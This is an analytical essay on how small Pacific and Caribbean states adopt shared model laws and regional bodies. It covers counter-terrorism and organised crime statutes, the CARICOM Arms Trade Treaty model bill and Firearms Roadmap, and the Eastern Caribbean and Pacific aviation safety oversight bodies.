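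The differences between the definitions probably matter more than the prison terms, because a state usually extradites a suspect only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Two people who plan a smuggling run could count as a criminal group in Vanuatu, but Nauru's law requires three. A court might rely on another offence, such as conspiracy, but the common text was meant to make that unnecessary.

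The model's main success was speed. The Republic of Nauru's *Counter Terrorism and Transnational Organised Crime Bill 2004* (2004) became law that November, less than two years after Downer's announcement. It has about 80 sections, which a country of about 10,000 people would have struggled to draft from scratch.

Treaty membership cannot explain why the islands legislated so quickly. Nauru passed its act eight years before ratifying the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (2000), and Niue passed its own six years before joining. Both became parties in 2012, and Tuvalu was still outside the convention in January 2020. Schloenhardt attributes most of the region's organised crime laws to pressure from larger neighbours and international organisations, and doubts that they reflect what the islands wanted. Plachecki adds in *Beyond the Southern Cross* that a Forum member which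 ignored the common goals could put its aid at risk. Caribbean states also passed finance laws under outside pressure.

Other members went their own way:

- Samoa passed its own terrorism act in 2002, before the model existed. According to Faasau, a newer bill of about 2010 did not match FATF's recommendations, so the act had to wait until 2014.
- The Cook Islands amended its Crimes Act in 2003 and 2004. The wording of its organised crime offence is close to the model's, but its rules are scattered over several statutes.
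- Fiji's Crimes Act of 2009 and the Marshall Islands' Criminal Code of 2011 contain conspiracy offences and nothing specific to organised criminal groups.

The Congress of the Federated States of Micronesia received an anti-terrorism bill, *C.B. No. 15-21*, in 2007 and a wider bill based on the Forum's model in 2008. Schloenhardt concludes that the wider bill apparently never passed, since none of its provisions appear in the 2014 consolidation of the national code. Yet the 1540 Committee's matrix cites the wider bill as an act, and the section numbers it gives fall within the bill's range. Unless Congress passed the bill later, the Committee has been crediting Micronesia with a law that does not exist.

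Enacted laws must also be implemented. Kiribati had an act by 2005, but according to Plachecki, its government relied heavily on aid and struggled to put the act into effect. Schloenhardt finds that the documented practical impact of the region's organised crime laws is rather limited.

### One statute for everything

A 2011 meeting in Auckland on Resolution 1540 discussed how one Pacific state had put its weapons offences into a single "omnibus" statute, which implements many international obligations at once. Participants thought this approach would appeal to states with few drafters. Cabinet and parliament consider one bill instead of many, and drafters write the definitions, penalties and police powers only once.

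The meeting did not name the state, but Palau fits the description. The *Counter-Terrorism Act of 2007* (2007), passed by Palau's national congress, the Olbiil Era Kelulau, gives effect to Resolution 1373, FATF's recommendations on terrorist financing and a long list of terrorism conventions. Schloenhardt does not count it among the acts based on the Forum's model, and it uses terms from American law, such as "probable cause". Section 29 makes it a crime to develop, possess, transport, import or export a weapon of mass destruction without the president's authority, and the definition covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In its matrix of December 2020, the 1540 Committee accepted this section, along with the act's general rules on accomplices, attempts and finance, as evidence for nearly every row on the prohibitions in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540. Jamaica, which has well over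 a hundred times Palau's population, did far worse on the same rows.

Omnibus drafting helped much less with the controls in paragraph 3. The Committee found nothing to enter for Palau on licensing, transit, trans-shipment, re-export or brokering. It did mark export-control legislation as present for all three kinds of weapon, but for nuclear and biological items the only basis was section 29. That section punishes someone who exports a nerve agent but doesn't help a customs officer with dual-use goods. Palau needed other statutes besides its omnibus law. Its only control list, which covers chemicals, comes from the Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act of 2005, and the clearest border controls in the matrix come from the Biosecurity Act of 2014.

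A long act written in a hurry also contains mistakes that a small legal office may not catch. Under section 6 of Palau's act, the minimum prison sentence is 10 years for a terrorism crime that kills somebody and 20 years for the other crimes. These minimums appear to be reversed. The list of offences refers to section 28 for weapons of mass destruction, but section 28 covers reports from airlines and shipping companies. Palau's *17 PNC Chapter 22 Terrorism*, the codified text, refers to the correct section. A company that uses a weapon of mass destruction faces a fine of up to $10 billion, many times Palau's annual economic output.

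Micronesia's experience suggests a further risk, that all the provisions of an omnibus bill can fail together. Its Congress did not pass the broad 2008 bill, but it did pass the narrower *Chemical Weapons Act 2013*. For a state with two or three government lawyers, an omnibus act still seems a sensible way to deal with the prohibitions, provided that an outside drafter checks the text. Export licensing is better left to a separate law because it requires continuing work.

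### Advisers, and what they left behind

Model laws need adapting, so the Forum sent teams of drafters to help governments do this, though Plachecki doubted how adaptable the laws were. By 2007 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had joined the Secretariat in an initiative to provide more legal help. A workshop statement circulated by the United Nations (2007) welcomed the initiative. The Secretariat also hosted a legal adviser in Suva. This was a good idea because an adviser in the region can answer a drafter's question within a day or two and remember the answer when the next government asks.

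The weakness was the funding, because outside donors paid for most of the region's counter-terrorism work, including NZ$3 million a year from New Zealand's Pacific Security Fund, and they funded projects more readily than permanent staff. When the money for an adviser ran out or the adviser left, members still had the model provisions but nobody employed to help use them. Most of the acts date from 2004 to 2009, when help was most plentiful, and Tonga's is the only later one among the six. This suggests that the help mattered, though the states keenest to legislate would probably have gone first anyway.

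The Pacific states also considered reporting collectively under Resolution 1373. New Zealand had told the UN that the paperwork was a heavy burden on small islands. Plachecki's 2005 research found that nobody had yet decided whether to allow collective reports. The states still report separately under Resolution 1540. Palau sent its first report in April 2008 and had not added to it by December 2020.

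Since then, help has mostly come through events. In September 2019 the IPU, the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, and New Zealand's House of Representatives held a seminar on the resolution for Pacific parliamentarians. The United Nations' *Information Note* (2025) describes a workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs ran in Sydney in March 2025. The European Union and the United Kingdom paid for it, and 25 representatives from 14 states attended. Two of those states were Australia and New Zealand, so the small islands sent, on average, at most about two officials each.

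At the workshop, delegates practised filling out the convention's annual declarations. According to the note, they also discussed in depth the need for export-control laws and lists of dual-use goods. CARICOM was discussing the same topics in 2010. The workshop was for each state's contact official or people who "could potentially assume such responsibility", which suggests that some governments had yet to fill the post.

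### Several agencies or one coordinator

The case for dividing the work among specialised bodies rests on how Pacific governments operate. A customs chief in Tarawa already knows the people at the Oceania Customs Organisation and trusts them on customs, but has little reason to deal with a weapons specialist. Specialised bodies can also fit a duty that seems remote to members into work they value for other reasons, as the Forum did when it included nuclear material in a law on terrorism and smuggling. If one body loses its funding, the others carry on, an advantage Dornan and Newton Cain saw in the region's overlapping groupings.

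However, some duties are no agency's responsibility. Export control cuts across law, customs and trade, so each Pacific agency could do its own part well and still leave a state without a working system. The empty rows in Palau's matrix are consistent with this. As early as 2005, Boister complained in *New Directions for Regional Cooperation in the Suppression of Transnational Crime* that coordination in the region was weak and that nobody monitored what the model laws achieved. In principle the Forum's Regional Security Committee, which meets every year, could do this. But the UN's list of participants at the Sydney workshop includes none of the Pacific agencies, and it was the UN's regional coordinator for Resolution 1540 who explained what help was available in the region.

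A single coordinator did not bring comprehensive export-control laws to CARICOM either, so the missing laws probably have more to do with weak consequences and low priority than with how a region organises its advisers. New Zealand has since paid for another model framework for small Pacific jurisdictions, which the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering put out for consultation. It covers international crime, corruption and money laundering, where outside pressure is strongest.

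A single coordinator at the Secretariat would still have been useful for keeping a list of which laws each parliament had passed, and with what changes. The coordinator could then have told the 1540 Committee that Micronesia's act was only a bill. The Forum published a new *Regional Transnational Organised Crime Disruption Strategy* (2024) for the years to 2028. Keeping such a list would need no new powers and perhaps a few weeks of one lawyer's time each year.

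## The CARICOM model law for the Arms Trade Treaty

CARICOM governments campaigned for the Arms Trade Treaty, the 2013 agreement on international sales of conventional weapons. Ten signed it on the day it opened for signature, and the group backed Trinidad and Tobago's bid to host the treaty's secretariat. In 2015 the CARICOM Implementing Agency for Crime and Security (IMPACS) began writing a model bill and model regulations for every member to use, and it finished in about a year. A decade later, there is no clear sign that any member has enacted the bill.

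### What the treaty requires at home

The treaty covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks and warships down to small arms, the category that matters most in the Caribbean. Each party must:

1. Run a national control system that licenses arms exports and regulates imports, transit and brokering (arranging sales between other countries).
2. Keep a control list of the weapons covered and send it to the secretariat. The Jamaica Customs Agency (2015) advised that states should also publish their lists.
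3. Name a competent authority to run the system and a contact point for other parties.
4. File an initial report on its laws within a year of the treaty taking effect for it, and report later changes.
5. File an annual report by 31 May on the previous year's arms exports and imports.

An official who receives an export application must apply two tests. First, the state must refuse outright if the sale would break a UN arms embargo or another of its treaty commitments, or if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If the sale passes that test, the official weighs the risk that the weapons would undermine peace or contribute to serious human rights abuses, terrorism or organised crime, and must refuse if that risk is still overriding after any precautions.

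The preamble to the *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) mentions that regional organisations can assist parties "upon request", so every duty on the list stays with the individual state.

### A year of drafting

The project ran from January 2015 to January 2016 with money from a UN trust fund for arms regulation. According to UNODA, IMPACS first compared the existing laws of fourteen member states with the treaty and recommended what a model law should contain, much as the programme for Resolution 1540 had planned to do for export controls. A special advisory committee met at the IMPACS office on 15 October 2015, and police and lawyers from the region attended a workshop to settle the critical points. The project produced final drafts of a bill and regulations.

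The CARICOM Secretariat then sent the model to governments in an official circular. The treaty obliges its parties to have a control system, but a government can build one by amending its firearms act instead of adopting the model. CARICOM IMPACS's *Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2023) therefore overstates the obligation with the claim that members "are now required to enact legislation according to the Model".

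### What the bill fixes and what it leaves open

The UNODA and IMPACS accounts of the project do not set out the model law's clauses, but the treaty determines much of what any such bill must contain. The bill contains the provisions that need a vote in parliament, while a minister can normally change the regulations later without a new act. The table shows the main decisions that the treaty leaves to each state, whichever draft it starts from.

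| Subject | What the treaty fixes | What each state has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Eight categories at least | Whether to control other weapons too |
| Authority | There must be one | Which office, and who hears appeals |
| Brokering | Some form of regulation | Registering brokers, licensing each deal, or both |
| Records | Export records for at least ten years | Who keeps them, and in what system |
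| Penalties | "Appropriate measures" to enforce the law | Fines and prison terms |

A regional drafter cannot complete the law for every state, partly because states may want different licensing authorities. In the Bahamas the commissioner of police is the licensing authority, according to the Bahamas Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) Regional Workshop on Practical Reporting for Caribbean States*. Another state might prefer its security ministry, since the police are also among the main buyers of imported guns.

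A model law also has to suit the trade it regulates. The Small Arms Survey's *Model Law to Assist Pacific States to Implement the Arms Trade Treaty*, a separate text sponsored by New Zealand, is based on the view that most Pacific countries see arms in transit and do not need elaborate export controls. Caribbean trade is similarly one-sided. Jamaica exported about 148 small arms in 2015 and imported 12,129. A Caribbean act that copied the export rules of a large arms producer would burden a small licensing office with procedures it rarely used.

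### What governments did with the model

In October 2023, more than seven years after the model was ready, IMPACS named no state that had enacted it. The available records suggest that governments kept working on their own firearms acts:

- Barbados planned in 2017 to amend its Firearms Act to comply with the treaty, according to the Barbados Government Information Service's *Barbados Embraces Arms Trade Treaty Reporting*.
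- Antigua and Barbuda cited its Firearms Act as the law controlling arms transfers in a national report to the UN, *International Transfers* (2020). Its lower house approved an amendment in 2024 that raised penalties, as described in Antigua.news' *Firearms Amendment Bill Approved in Lower House* (2024).
- Saint Lucia was still having its Firearms Act assessed against the treaty in March 2023, at a workshop described in UNODC's *Legislative Workshop on the Implementation of the Firearms Protocol*.
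- Jamaica passed a new firearms act in 2022. The government plans to amend it in 2026/27, according to the Jamaica Information Service's *Key Crime-Fighting Legislation Prioritised* (2026).

Some of these governments may have borrowed clauses from the CARICOM text, and a smaller state may have enacted it without attracting notice. Nobody seems to have published a list of the states that have done either.

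The model law probably saved drafting time for any state that used it. To illustrate with invented figures, if a government lawyer needs four months to write an arms trade bill from scratch and one month to adapt the model, each state that adapts it saves three months. Fourteen states would save 42 months in total, but only if all of them used the model.

Having a draft law was not enough in Guyana, which had a bill two years before IMPACS began drafting but lacked the votes to pass it. In June 2013 its foreign minister, Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, asked the National Assembly to approve ratification of the treaty and pointed out that a bill to put the necessary domestic law in place had already failed there for lack of opposition support. In the debate, recorded in the Parliament of Guyana's *Ratification Of The Arms Trade Treaty*, she called it "a travesty" that illegal import, export and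 diversion of arms were still not offences. Guyana ratified the treaty on 4 July anyway.

### One annual report out of 33

The Stimson Center's 2018 study gives the best picture of the region in the years after the model law appeared. Its researchers counted the reports that the treaty's secretariat had received by 30 June 2018. They also interviewed officials from ten CARICOM states and collected worksheets from them at workshops in 2017, and sent governments a questionnaire asking what help they needed.

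Twelve CARICOM states were parties to the treaty. By August 2016 all twelve had passed the deadline for an initial report, but only Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago had filed one. Annual reporting was worse. Nine of the parties had three annual reports due by the end of May 2018 and the other three had two each, but the secretariat had only one of these 33 reports, from Jamaica.

Eight governments had also completed a survey of their laws, most using a short version that CARICOM sent out in 2014. Of the seven that were parties to the treaty, six regulated arms imports and three licensed exports, but only one reported having measures to enforce the treaty's rules. These answers probably describe the laws before the model existed.

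Governments were slow to take up the model law. In their 2017 answers to the questionnaire, Dominica and Saint Lucia both listed "model legislation" among the things they needed, although IMPACS had finished the CARICOM text the year before. Another government asked for help turning the CARICOM model into national legislation. Either the circular had not reached the officials who dealt with the treaty, or they wanted something closer to a finished bill.

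The Stimson Center attributed slow implementation to low priority and scarce resources. Both reasons came largely from the officials responsible, who had an obvious interest in stressing scarcity. The reporting figures give some support to each. The two states that filed are among the region's larger administrations, as one would expect if staff were the main constraint. But Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines all reported in 2018 under the UN Programme of Action on small arms, a political commitment that covers much of the same ground, while their legally required treaty reports were overdue. All twelve parties had also at some time reported their arms trade to another UN register, and the treaty lets states reuse that information, so some of the others evidently could have filed.

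Many officials at the workshops did not know that they had to report. In some states the government or staff had changed, and the new official had never received the file. A statute can do little about this, but a regional official who keeps a calendar of deadlines could help. At a reporting seminar described by UNLIREC in July 2017, Deborah Payne, permanent secretary in Barbados's attorney general's office, said that small islands could relate to the "reporting burden which treaties demand". In 2024 another workshop, in Nassau, brought together 17 officials from ten Caribbean states with low reporting rates.

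A model law could not meet most of the needs that governments listed. Barbados wanted advice on setting up a control agency and training for customs officers in identifying weapons. Grenada wanted help collecting data, an X-ray machine and separate storage for arms and ammunition. Eight years later, CARICOM was still telling the UN that limited capacity was a major challenge for many of its members, in a statement that Bahamas Trade Info published as *CARICOM Reaffirms Commitment to Combating Illicit Small Arms Trade*.

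### The Firearms Roadmap

The region's next attempt added targets and regular reviews. In October 2020 the fifteen CARICOM members and the Dominican Republic adopted the Caribbean Firearms Roadmap, a ten-year plan to improve firearms laws, reduce smuggling, strengthen policing and secure official stocks. IMPACS and UNLIREC look after it together. Each state is supposed to write a national action plan, assess its starting position and report its progress using common indicators. The members meet every year.

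UNLIREC's *Caribbean Firearms Roadmap* (2022) compares the duties under the Arms Trade Treaty with those under four other firearms agreements, and one of its actions is for governments to update their existing firearms acts. This makes sense for a small legal office, because one revised act can cover licensing, record-keeping and brokering for several agreements. It may also be why few governments took up a separate arms trade bill.

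*Caribbean Firearms Roadmap 2025 Mid-Term Review* (Brooks, 2025) assessed the roadmap's first five years using more than 60 documents, six group discussions and consultations with 83 people. By August 2025, 13 of the 16 states had drafted an action plan and nine had formally approved theirs. Many plans listed priorities without activities or budgets. Practical work had gone further. Partners had helped destroy more than three million rounds of ammunition, and the region had four accredited customs trainers of its own.

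The monitoring itself worked badly. Data were so scarce that Brooks had to rely mainly on interviews, and some states had struggled to complete their baseline assessments. She blames a staff shortage and a complicated set of indicators, which was designed after the plan instead of alongside it. One indicator counts the firearms laws that take account of gender or youth. The planners of a similar roadmap for Central America have since chosen a smaller set of indicators.

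Brooks says several countries have updated their firearms laws, some of which deal with 3D-printed guns or raise penalties, but she doesn't name the countries or say how many there are. Her generally positive verdict deserves some caution because Canada funded the review, the two bodies in charge of the Roadmap were responsible for carrying it out, and most of the people she consulted had a part in the programme.

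### Does monitoring make the difference?

The Roadmap's 13 draft plans and unknown number of new laws overstate its progress relative to the model law, which no state is known to have enacted. Plans, like reports, don't need a vote in parliament. Some of the new laws would probably have passed without the Roadmap, because voters frightened by gun crime ask for longer sentences. Few of these voters ask for export risk assessments or rules on brokers, the parts of the treaty that a firearms act is most likely to lack.

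The region almost completely ignored the Arms Trade Treaty's own monitoring, which consists of reports that the secretariat passes on to the other parties. The Roadmap adds people who follow up. Officials in each capital are responsible for reporting, two agencies ask for the results, and governments without a plan meet every year with neighbours who have one. This seems to help a little, mostly with planning and coordination, but there is no good evidence yet that it gets acts through parliament. At a UN event in June 2026, Callixtus Joseph of IMPACS called for a move to "measurable implementation", according to CARICOM IMPACS's *Caribbean countries tackle gun trafficking at UN BMS9 side event* (2026).

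Two other CARICOM model laws have done better without such elaborate monitoring. The region's Legal Affairs Committee approved a model law on arrest warrants in 2024. *Four Caribbean States Pass Warrant Laws* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that four of the six parties to the warrant treaty, Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Guyana and Saint Lucia, had passed national laws for the scheme by December 2026. Lawyers from Barbados and from Trinidad and Tobago drafted the model, but neither country was among the four.

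The other model law concerns passenger data. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines passed its version in 2026, according to St Vincent Times' *SVG govt passes travel data bill to bolster border security* (2026). Antigua and Barbuda was preparing a bill on the same subject in June, according to Antigua.news' *Government Advances Sweeping Legislative Reform Agenda Ahead of Parliamentary Sitting* (2026).

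The warrant and passenger laws each give a state access to a regional system it wants. A country with the warrant law can use a shared system for arresting fugitives in neighbouring countries. Under the passenger law, airlines and ships send their data through a single CARICOM portal, a centre in Barbados handles it, and IMPACS stores it in a regional database in Trinidad. The arms trade bill gives no such access. A government that enacts it must set up an export licensing system, maintain a control list and keep records, while its police can go on issuing gun licences under the old act.

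## Shared aviation safety bodies in the Eastern Caribbean and the Pacific

A government that falls behind on the Chicago Convention on civil aviation can lose air routes, because the United States stops that country's airlines from adding flights, whereas one that neglects its Arms Trade Treaty reports loses little that voters would notice. Two groups of small states have pooled the work that the convention requires. Six countries in the Eastern Caribbean share one regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA), which certifies airlines itself. Members of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) borrow its inspectors but make their own decisions. ECCAA won its members the top US safety rating, which most of them could probably not have earned alone. All six lost it on the same day in 2020, and more than five years later they were still trying to regain it.

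### What safety oversight involves

Safety oversight is a government's work to ensure that airlines, pilots, mechanics and airports meet the standards the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets under the convention. For instance, an airline needs an air operator certificate from its home state before it can sell seats. Inspectors read the airline's manuals, check its maintenance and crew training, and watch a demonstration flight. They continue to inspect the airline after it is certified, and someone must have the power to suspend the certificate.

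ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011) divides safety oversight into eight "critical elements". A state needs an aviation act, detailed operating regulations and an authority to apply them. The authority needs qualified staff and technical guidance. It must issue licences and certificates, monitor the holders, and ensure that known safety problems are fixed. ICAO audits each state on these elements and publishes a score, roughly the percentage of audit questions that the state answers satisfactorily. ICAO put the global average at 67.71 percent at the end of 2024. Fixing known problems was the weakest element, at 57.14 percent.

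ICAO found from the audits that states fail mostly because they lack money and qualified people. A country with a handful of aircraft may not have enough work for a full-time airworthiness inspector, and its airlines and airports bring in too little revenue to pay for one. Public-service salaries may also be too low to keep an inspector whom an airline wants to hire.

### What a state may hand over

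ICAO encourages states in this position to set up a regional safety oversight organisation. The organisation can give members advice and technical help or carry out oversight functions for them, and ICAO considers the second role the most efficient use of scarce experts. For example, a state may let regional inspectors examine an airline that has applied for a certificate, and may even make the regional body accountable for that inspection. The state remains responsible and must be able to monitor the work.

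The manual also lists points the founding agreement should settle, such as whose regulations the inspectors apply, what national inspectors still do, and how each state will check the body's work. Regional staff should take instructions only from the regional body, so that a minister cannot order an inspector to approve an airline. Governments therefore have to supervise the body closely without directing its inspectors.

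Ratajczyk sorts these arrangements into three levels according to how much the states delegate.

| Level | What the regional body does | Who issues the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies inspectors, who work under the host state's authority | The state |
| 2 | Carries out the technical work as an organisation and recommends a decision | The state |
| 3 | Carries out the technical work and decides | The regional body |

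Levels 1 and 2 are forms of shared inspectorate, and a Level 3 body is a shared regulator. An airline that operates in several countries may face one inspection at Level 2 but still need several approvals, whereas at Level 3 it needs only one. The legal requirements also rise with each level. Even a Level 1 inspector needs a basis in national law, or the airline could lawfully refuse entry. Level 3 needs a binding international agreement and, outside the European Union, usually a national act.

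Few groups of states have gone that far. In mid-2014 Ratajczyk counted only three working Level 3 bodies: the European Union's aviation safety agency, the Interstate Aviation Committee of former Soviet states, and ECCAA. One reason is that governments are protective of their sovereignty, but Ratajczyk argues that a state can keep its sovereignty and still let another body exercise part of it.

### One authority for six states

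ECCAA serves the six independent members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS) that are parties to the Chicago Convention in their own right: Saint Lucia, Grenada, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. It handles almost all functions for its members, whereas the European agency handles only certain ones. Ratajczyk therefore regards ECCAA as a single civil aviation authority for six countries.

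The Eastern Caribbean arrangement combines Level 3 with Level 1. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) issues the certificates, and each state's aviation act treats it as the national authority and gives its inspectors the powers of national officers. An inspector can therefore enter a hangar in Grenada under Grenadian law and one in Saint Lucia under Saint Lucian law. When a new airline, LIAT 2020, applied for its operator's certificate in April 2024, ECCAA supervised demonstration flights from Antigua to Saint Kitts and Saint Lucia. One authority is clearly in charge, unlike in the Scandinavian arrangement that ICAO criticised, where three authorities signed one airline's certificate.

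This was easier in the Eastern Caribbean because the shared office came first. Britain appointed the first director of a joint aviation directorate for the islands in 1957, before any of the six became independent, and the directorate eventually became ECCAA. There were therefore few national jobs to lose, whereas governments elsewhere would have to close or shrink a national office to create a Level 3 body.

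However, ECCAA did not fully control the rules it enforced. None of the 14 regional bodies that Ratajczyk studied could make law. ECCAA's technical proposals go to the OECS Authority (the heads of government) and the OECS Assembly. Each state has also had to issue its own aviation regulations and publish them in its official gazette. The six states therefore shared an inspectorate and a single signature on certificates, but each still had to keep its own legislation up to date.

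The arrangement worked well at first. Searchlight (2006), a newspaper in Saint Vincent, reported in March 2006 that ECCAA had obtained Category 1, the higher of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) two ratings for foreign aviation authorities. A speaker at the celebration said that getting harmonised legislation through each state had been one of the significant challenges. LIAT, the regional airline, was the first carrier to pass ECCAA's recertification, and ECCAA then opened negotiations with the FAA. Caribbean News Service dates the rating to 2007, but the 2006 report is more reliable because it appeared at the time, and ECCAA's site shows Ralph Gonsalves, the prime minister of Saint Vincent, accepting the certificate from the US ambassador.

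Gonsalves warned against complacency and wanted the upkeep of standards to be a permanent item on ECCAA's agenda. A second article in Searchlight (2006) reported that the FAA would return for a follow-up inspection in six months.

### The joint downgrade of 2020

The FAA assesses the aviation authority of any country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell seats through a US partner. It checks compliance with ICAO's standards, not with American rules. In 2019 it reviewed ECCAA and made 14 recommendations. Many were administrative, according to the OECS's *Communiqué* (2020), and ECCAA quickly carried out 11 of them. The remaining three required legal changes in every member state:

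- Each state had to finish issuing its safety oversight regulations and publish them in its gazette.
- Each had to legislate on Article 83bis, the convention's rule on transferring duties for an aircraft between states.
- Each had to amend its law so that ECCAA's director general could write, issue and revise operating regulations.

The changes were under way but incomplete when the FAA (2020) announced on 8 May 2020 that it had given the OECS a single Category 2 rating covering all six states. The aviation news service ch-aviation noted that the FAA had not specified the breaches. The FAA's announcement gave only the general meaning of Category 2, which is that a country's laws fall short of international standards or that its authority has a weakness such as too little expertise, poor records or inadequate inspections.

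Two days after the downgrade, the OECS said the outstanding matters were regulatory and cast no doubt on the safety of the region's airlines and airports. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the FAA let existing flights continue, which it probably would not have done if it had thought the aircraft were dangerous.

A Category 2 rating restricts the airlines of the countries concerned in four main ways:

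1. They may continue their existing services to the United States, but only at current levels and under closer FAA surveillance.
2. They may not add routes or change their services.
3. They lose the freedom that Category 1 gives to carry a US airline's flight code, which helps to sell seats to connecting passengers.
4. They can get around the ban on new services only by hiring an aircraft and crew from a properly supervised US airline or from an authorised airline based in a Category 1 country.

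The rating does not restrict American airlines flying to the islands, although local reports often suggest that it does. An article on WiredJA (2025), a Caribbean news site, blamed Category 2 for new routes from Boston and Philadelphia going to Nassau instead of Antigua, but a US airline could have opened either route to Antigua despite the rating. The same article notes that Antigua's airport had its busiest day ever in December 2024, with 51 flights, more than four years after the downgrade.

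The main losers are local airlines that plan to expand. Prime Minister Gaston Browne of Antigua and Barbuda wants LIAT to fly to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. In The Daily Herald's *LIAT eyes servicing US territories once FAA Cat. 1 status restored*, he described the rating as the only obstacle. Even for local airlines, the harm was probably small at first. The new LIAT was still applying for its basic certificate in April 2024, so for almost four years the airline with the most obvious interest in new US routes could not have flown them, whatever the rating.

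### Five years to change three laws

The heads of government met on 10 May 2020, two days after the announcement, a level of attention that CARICOM's coordinator for Resolution 1540 never received. They agreed to pay their arrears to ECCAA and keep up with future payments, and they considered copying Antigua and Barbuda, which sets aside money from airport or other fees for its contribution. They promised to fill seats on ECCAA's board, accepted ICAO's offer to review its structure, and told the OECS Commission to make sure the missing laws were passed. They also sent a diplomatic mission to Washington.

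Money and management were thus part of the problem, although the OECS presented the outstanding failures as legal ones. A regulator whose governments owe it money cannot easily recruit or train inspectors. The arrears also weakened the governments' claim that they were supervising ECCAA properly, as ICAO's rule on responsibility requires.

The legal changes took far longer than the heads of government had intended. In May 2022 the states signed a declaration of intent to harmonise their aviation legislation and give ECCAA "more teeth", according to Searchlight's *ECCAA aims to return to Tier One status* (2022). They had already harmonised it once, for the rating in 2006. Matching acts diverge if each legislature has to update its own whenever ICAO changes a standard. By April 2024 only Antigua and Barbuda had gazetted the regulations, its development commissioner said in Antigua.news' *Antigua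 and Barbuda, OECS aims to regain top airport rating* (2024). The other states were supposed to finish in time for an upgrade that year.

They missed that target. In an undated Antigua News Room report, *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing*, ECCAA's director general, Anthony Whittier, eventually announced that the major regulatory reforms were complete. He spoke during a US government shutdown, apparently the one in late 2025, which had disrupted his team's monthly meetings with the FAA. The FAA still had to make a preliminary visit and then a formal assessment. So ECCAA dealt with 11 recommendations between the 2019 review and the May 2020 downgrade, while the three that depended on national governments took about five more years.

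American officials also wanted ECCAA to have more autonomy, which Antigua.news described as freedom from direct political influence. According to ICAO's manual, aviation authorities do better when they are autonomous and have secure funding. Two of the reforms discussed in 2020 would make ECCAA more autonomous. A dedicated fee would make it less dependent on annual payments from finance ministries, and the power to issue operating regulations would let its director general adopt a new ICAO standard without waiting for six governments.

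That power goes beyond what Ratajczyk found in any regional body in 2014, though the head of the FAA in the United States and many national aviation authorities can issue binding regulations. The FAA seems to have held ECCAA to the standard of a national authority because ECCAA acts as one. The power would let an unelected regional official make rules for people in six countries. In the European Union, a parliament and courts act as a check on the aviation rules made for its members. Ratajczyk would at least want airlines and pilots to be able to challenge a regional body's decisions before an independent judge. The risk seems acceptable for technical rules that mostly copy ICAO standards, if parliaments can still overturn them.

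There is no sign that the six had regained Category 1 by mid-2026. *Fernandez Says Antigua Preparing for Critical Aviation Audit*, another undated report from Antigua News Room, reports that Antigua's aviation minister told parliament a major audit was due in January. This was probably the ICAO audit that WiredJA expected in 2026. He wanted to be ready "so we don't lose our Category Two status", but Category 2 is already the FAA's lowest. A bad ICAO audit could still produce a "significant safety concern", ICAO's term for its most serious findings, and make it harder to persuade the FAA to restore Category 1. ICAO's July 2026 newsletter gives audit totals only for 2025, so it does not show how the Eastern Caribbean did.

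*Strengthening of the ECCAA and the safety and security oversight systems* describes ICAO's support programme for the six states. The programme's aims include regaining Category 1. Its supporters are Canada, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States, whose own aviation agency downgraded the ECCAA.

### How Montserrat kept Category 1

Montserrat, an island of about 4,000 people, is also a full member of the OECS, but it kept its Category 1 rating in 2020. It is a British Overseas Territory, and the United Kingdom oversees its aviation. According to ch-aviation, it shares the British rating with Anguilla, the British Virgin Islands, and the Turks and Caicos Islands. Anguilla and the British Virgin Islands also belong to the OECS, so the organisation has members in both FAA categories.

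The smallest full member thus did best without relying only on its own staff or laws to meet the standard. Montserrat also shares a rating with others, but the United Kingdom, a large state with a complete aviation authority, is responsible for all of them under the Chicago Convention. No cross-border delegation is therefore needed.

Independent neighbours cannot copy this. ICAO's rules would let Saint Lucia hire British inspectors for its technical work, but it would still have to sign the certificates, keep its regulations up to date and pass its own audits. Article 83bis would let it transfer some duties for particular aircraft to another state, but not its whole oversight system. The nearest equivalent for independent states would be a joint authority that a large neighbour agreed to run and mostly pay for. That neighbour would also have to accept some of the blame when things went wrong.

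### Borrowed inspectors in the Pacific

The Pacific states began without a shared directorate. Ministers of the Pacific Islands Forum decided in 1998 to create a regional safety office. The Pacific Islands Civil Aviation Safety and Security Treaty opened for signature in 2004 and took effect in 2005, after five states had ratified it. ICAO cites these seven years as a warning that treaties are slow. A group that already has a regional organisation can often save time by attaching the aviation agreement to its existing treaty. CARICOM created its aviation safety body, which is separate from ECCAA, this way in 2008, as soon as four states had signed the agreement.

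PASO has ten member states according to ICAO's manual and eight according to Dornan and Newton Cain. The difference may reflect how many states had joined or were active at the time.

Ratajczyk places PASO at Level 1 or 2. When one of its inspectors works in a member state, the treaty treats the inspector as an officer of that state's aviation administration, with at least the same rights as local officers. The inspector examines the airline or airport and reports the findings. The national authority then decides whether to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate. If the national authority ignores the report, PASO cannot overrule it.

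The PASO arrangement protects governments' control but makes PASO's income uncertain. Eastern Caribbean governments have no separate authority to use instead of ECCAA, whereas a Pacific government can use its own inspector, find another supplier or postpone the inspection. This may help explain the weak demand that Dornan and Newton Cain found.

If users pay for the service, low demand can raise the price and reduce demand further. In an invented example, a team of three inspectors costs $450,000 a year and ten states each buy 30 days of its time, so each day has to cost $1,500. If five of the states stop buying, the team's cost stays the same, so the price for the others doubles to $3,000 a day, which may drive more of them away. A donor can cover the gap, but ICAO advises regional bodies not to depend entirely on donors and suggests a small safety charge on each passenger instead. On islands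 with few flights, such a charge would have to be high to raise much money.

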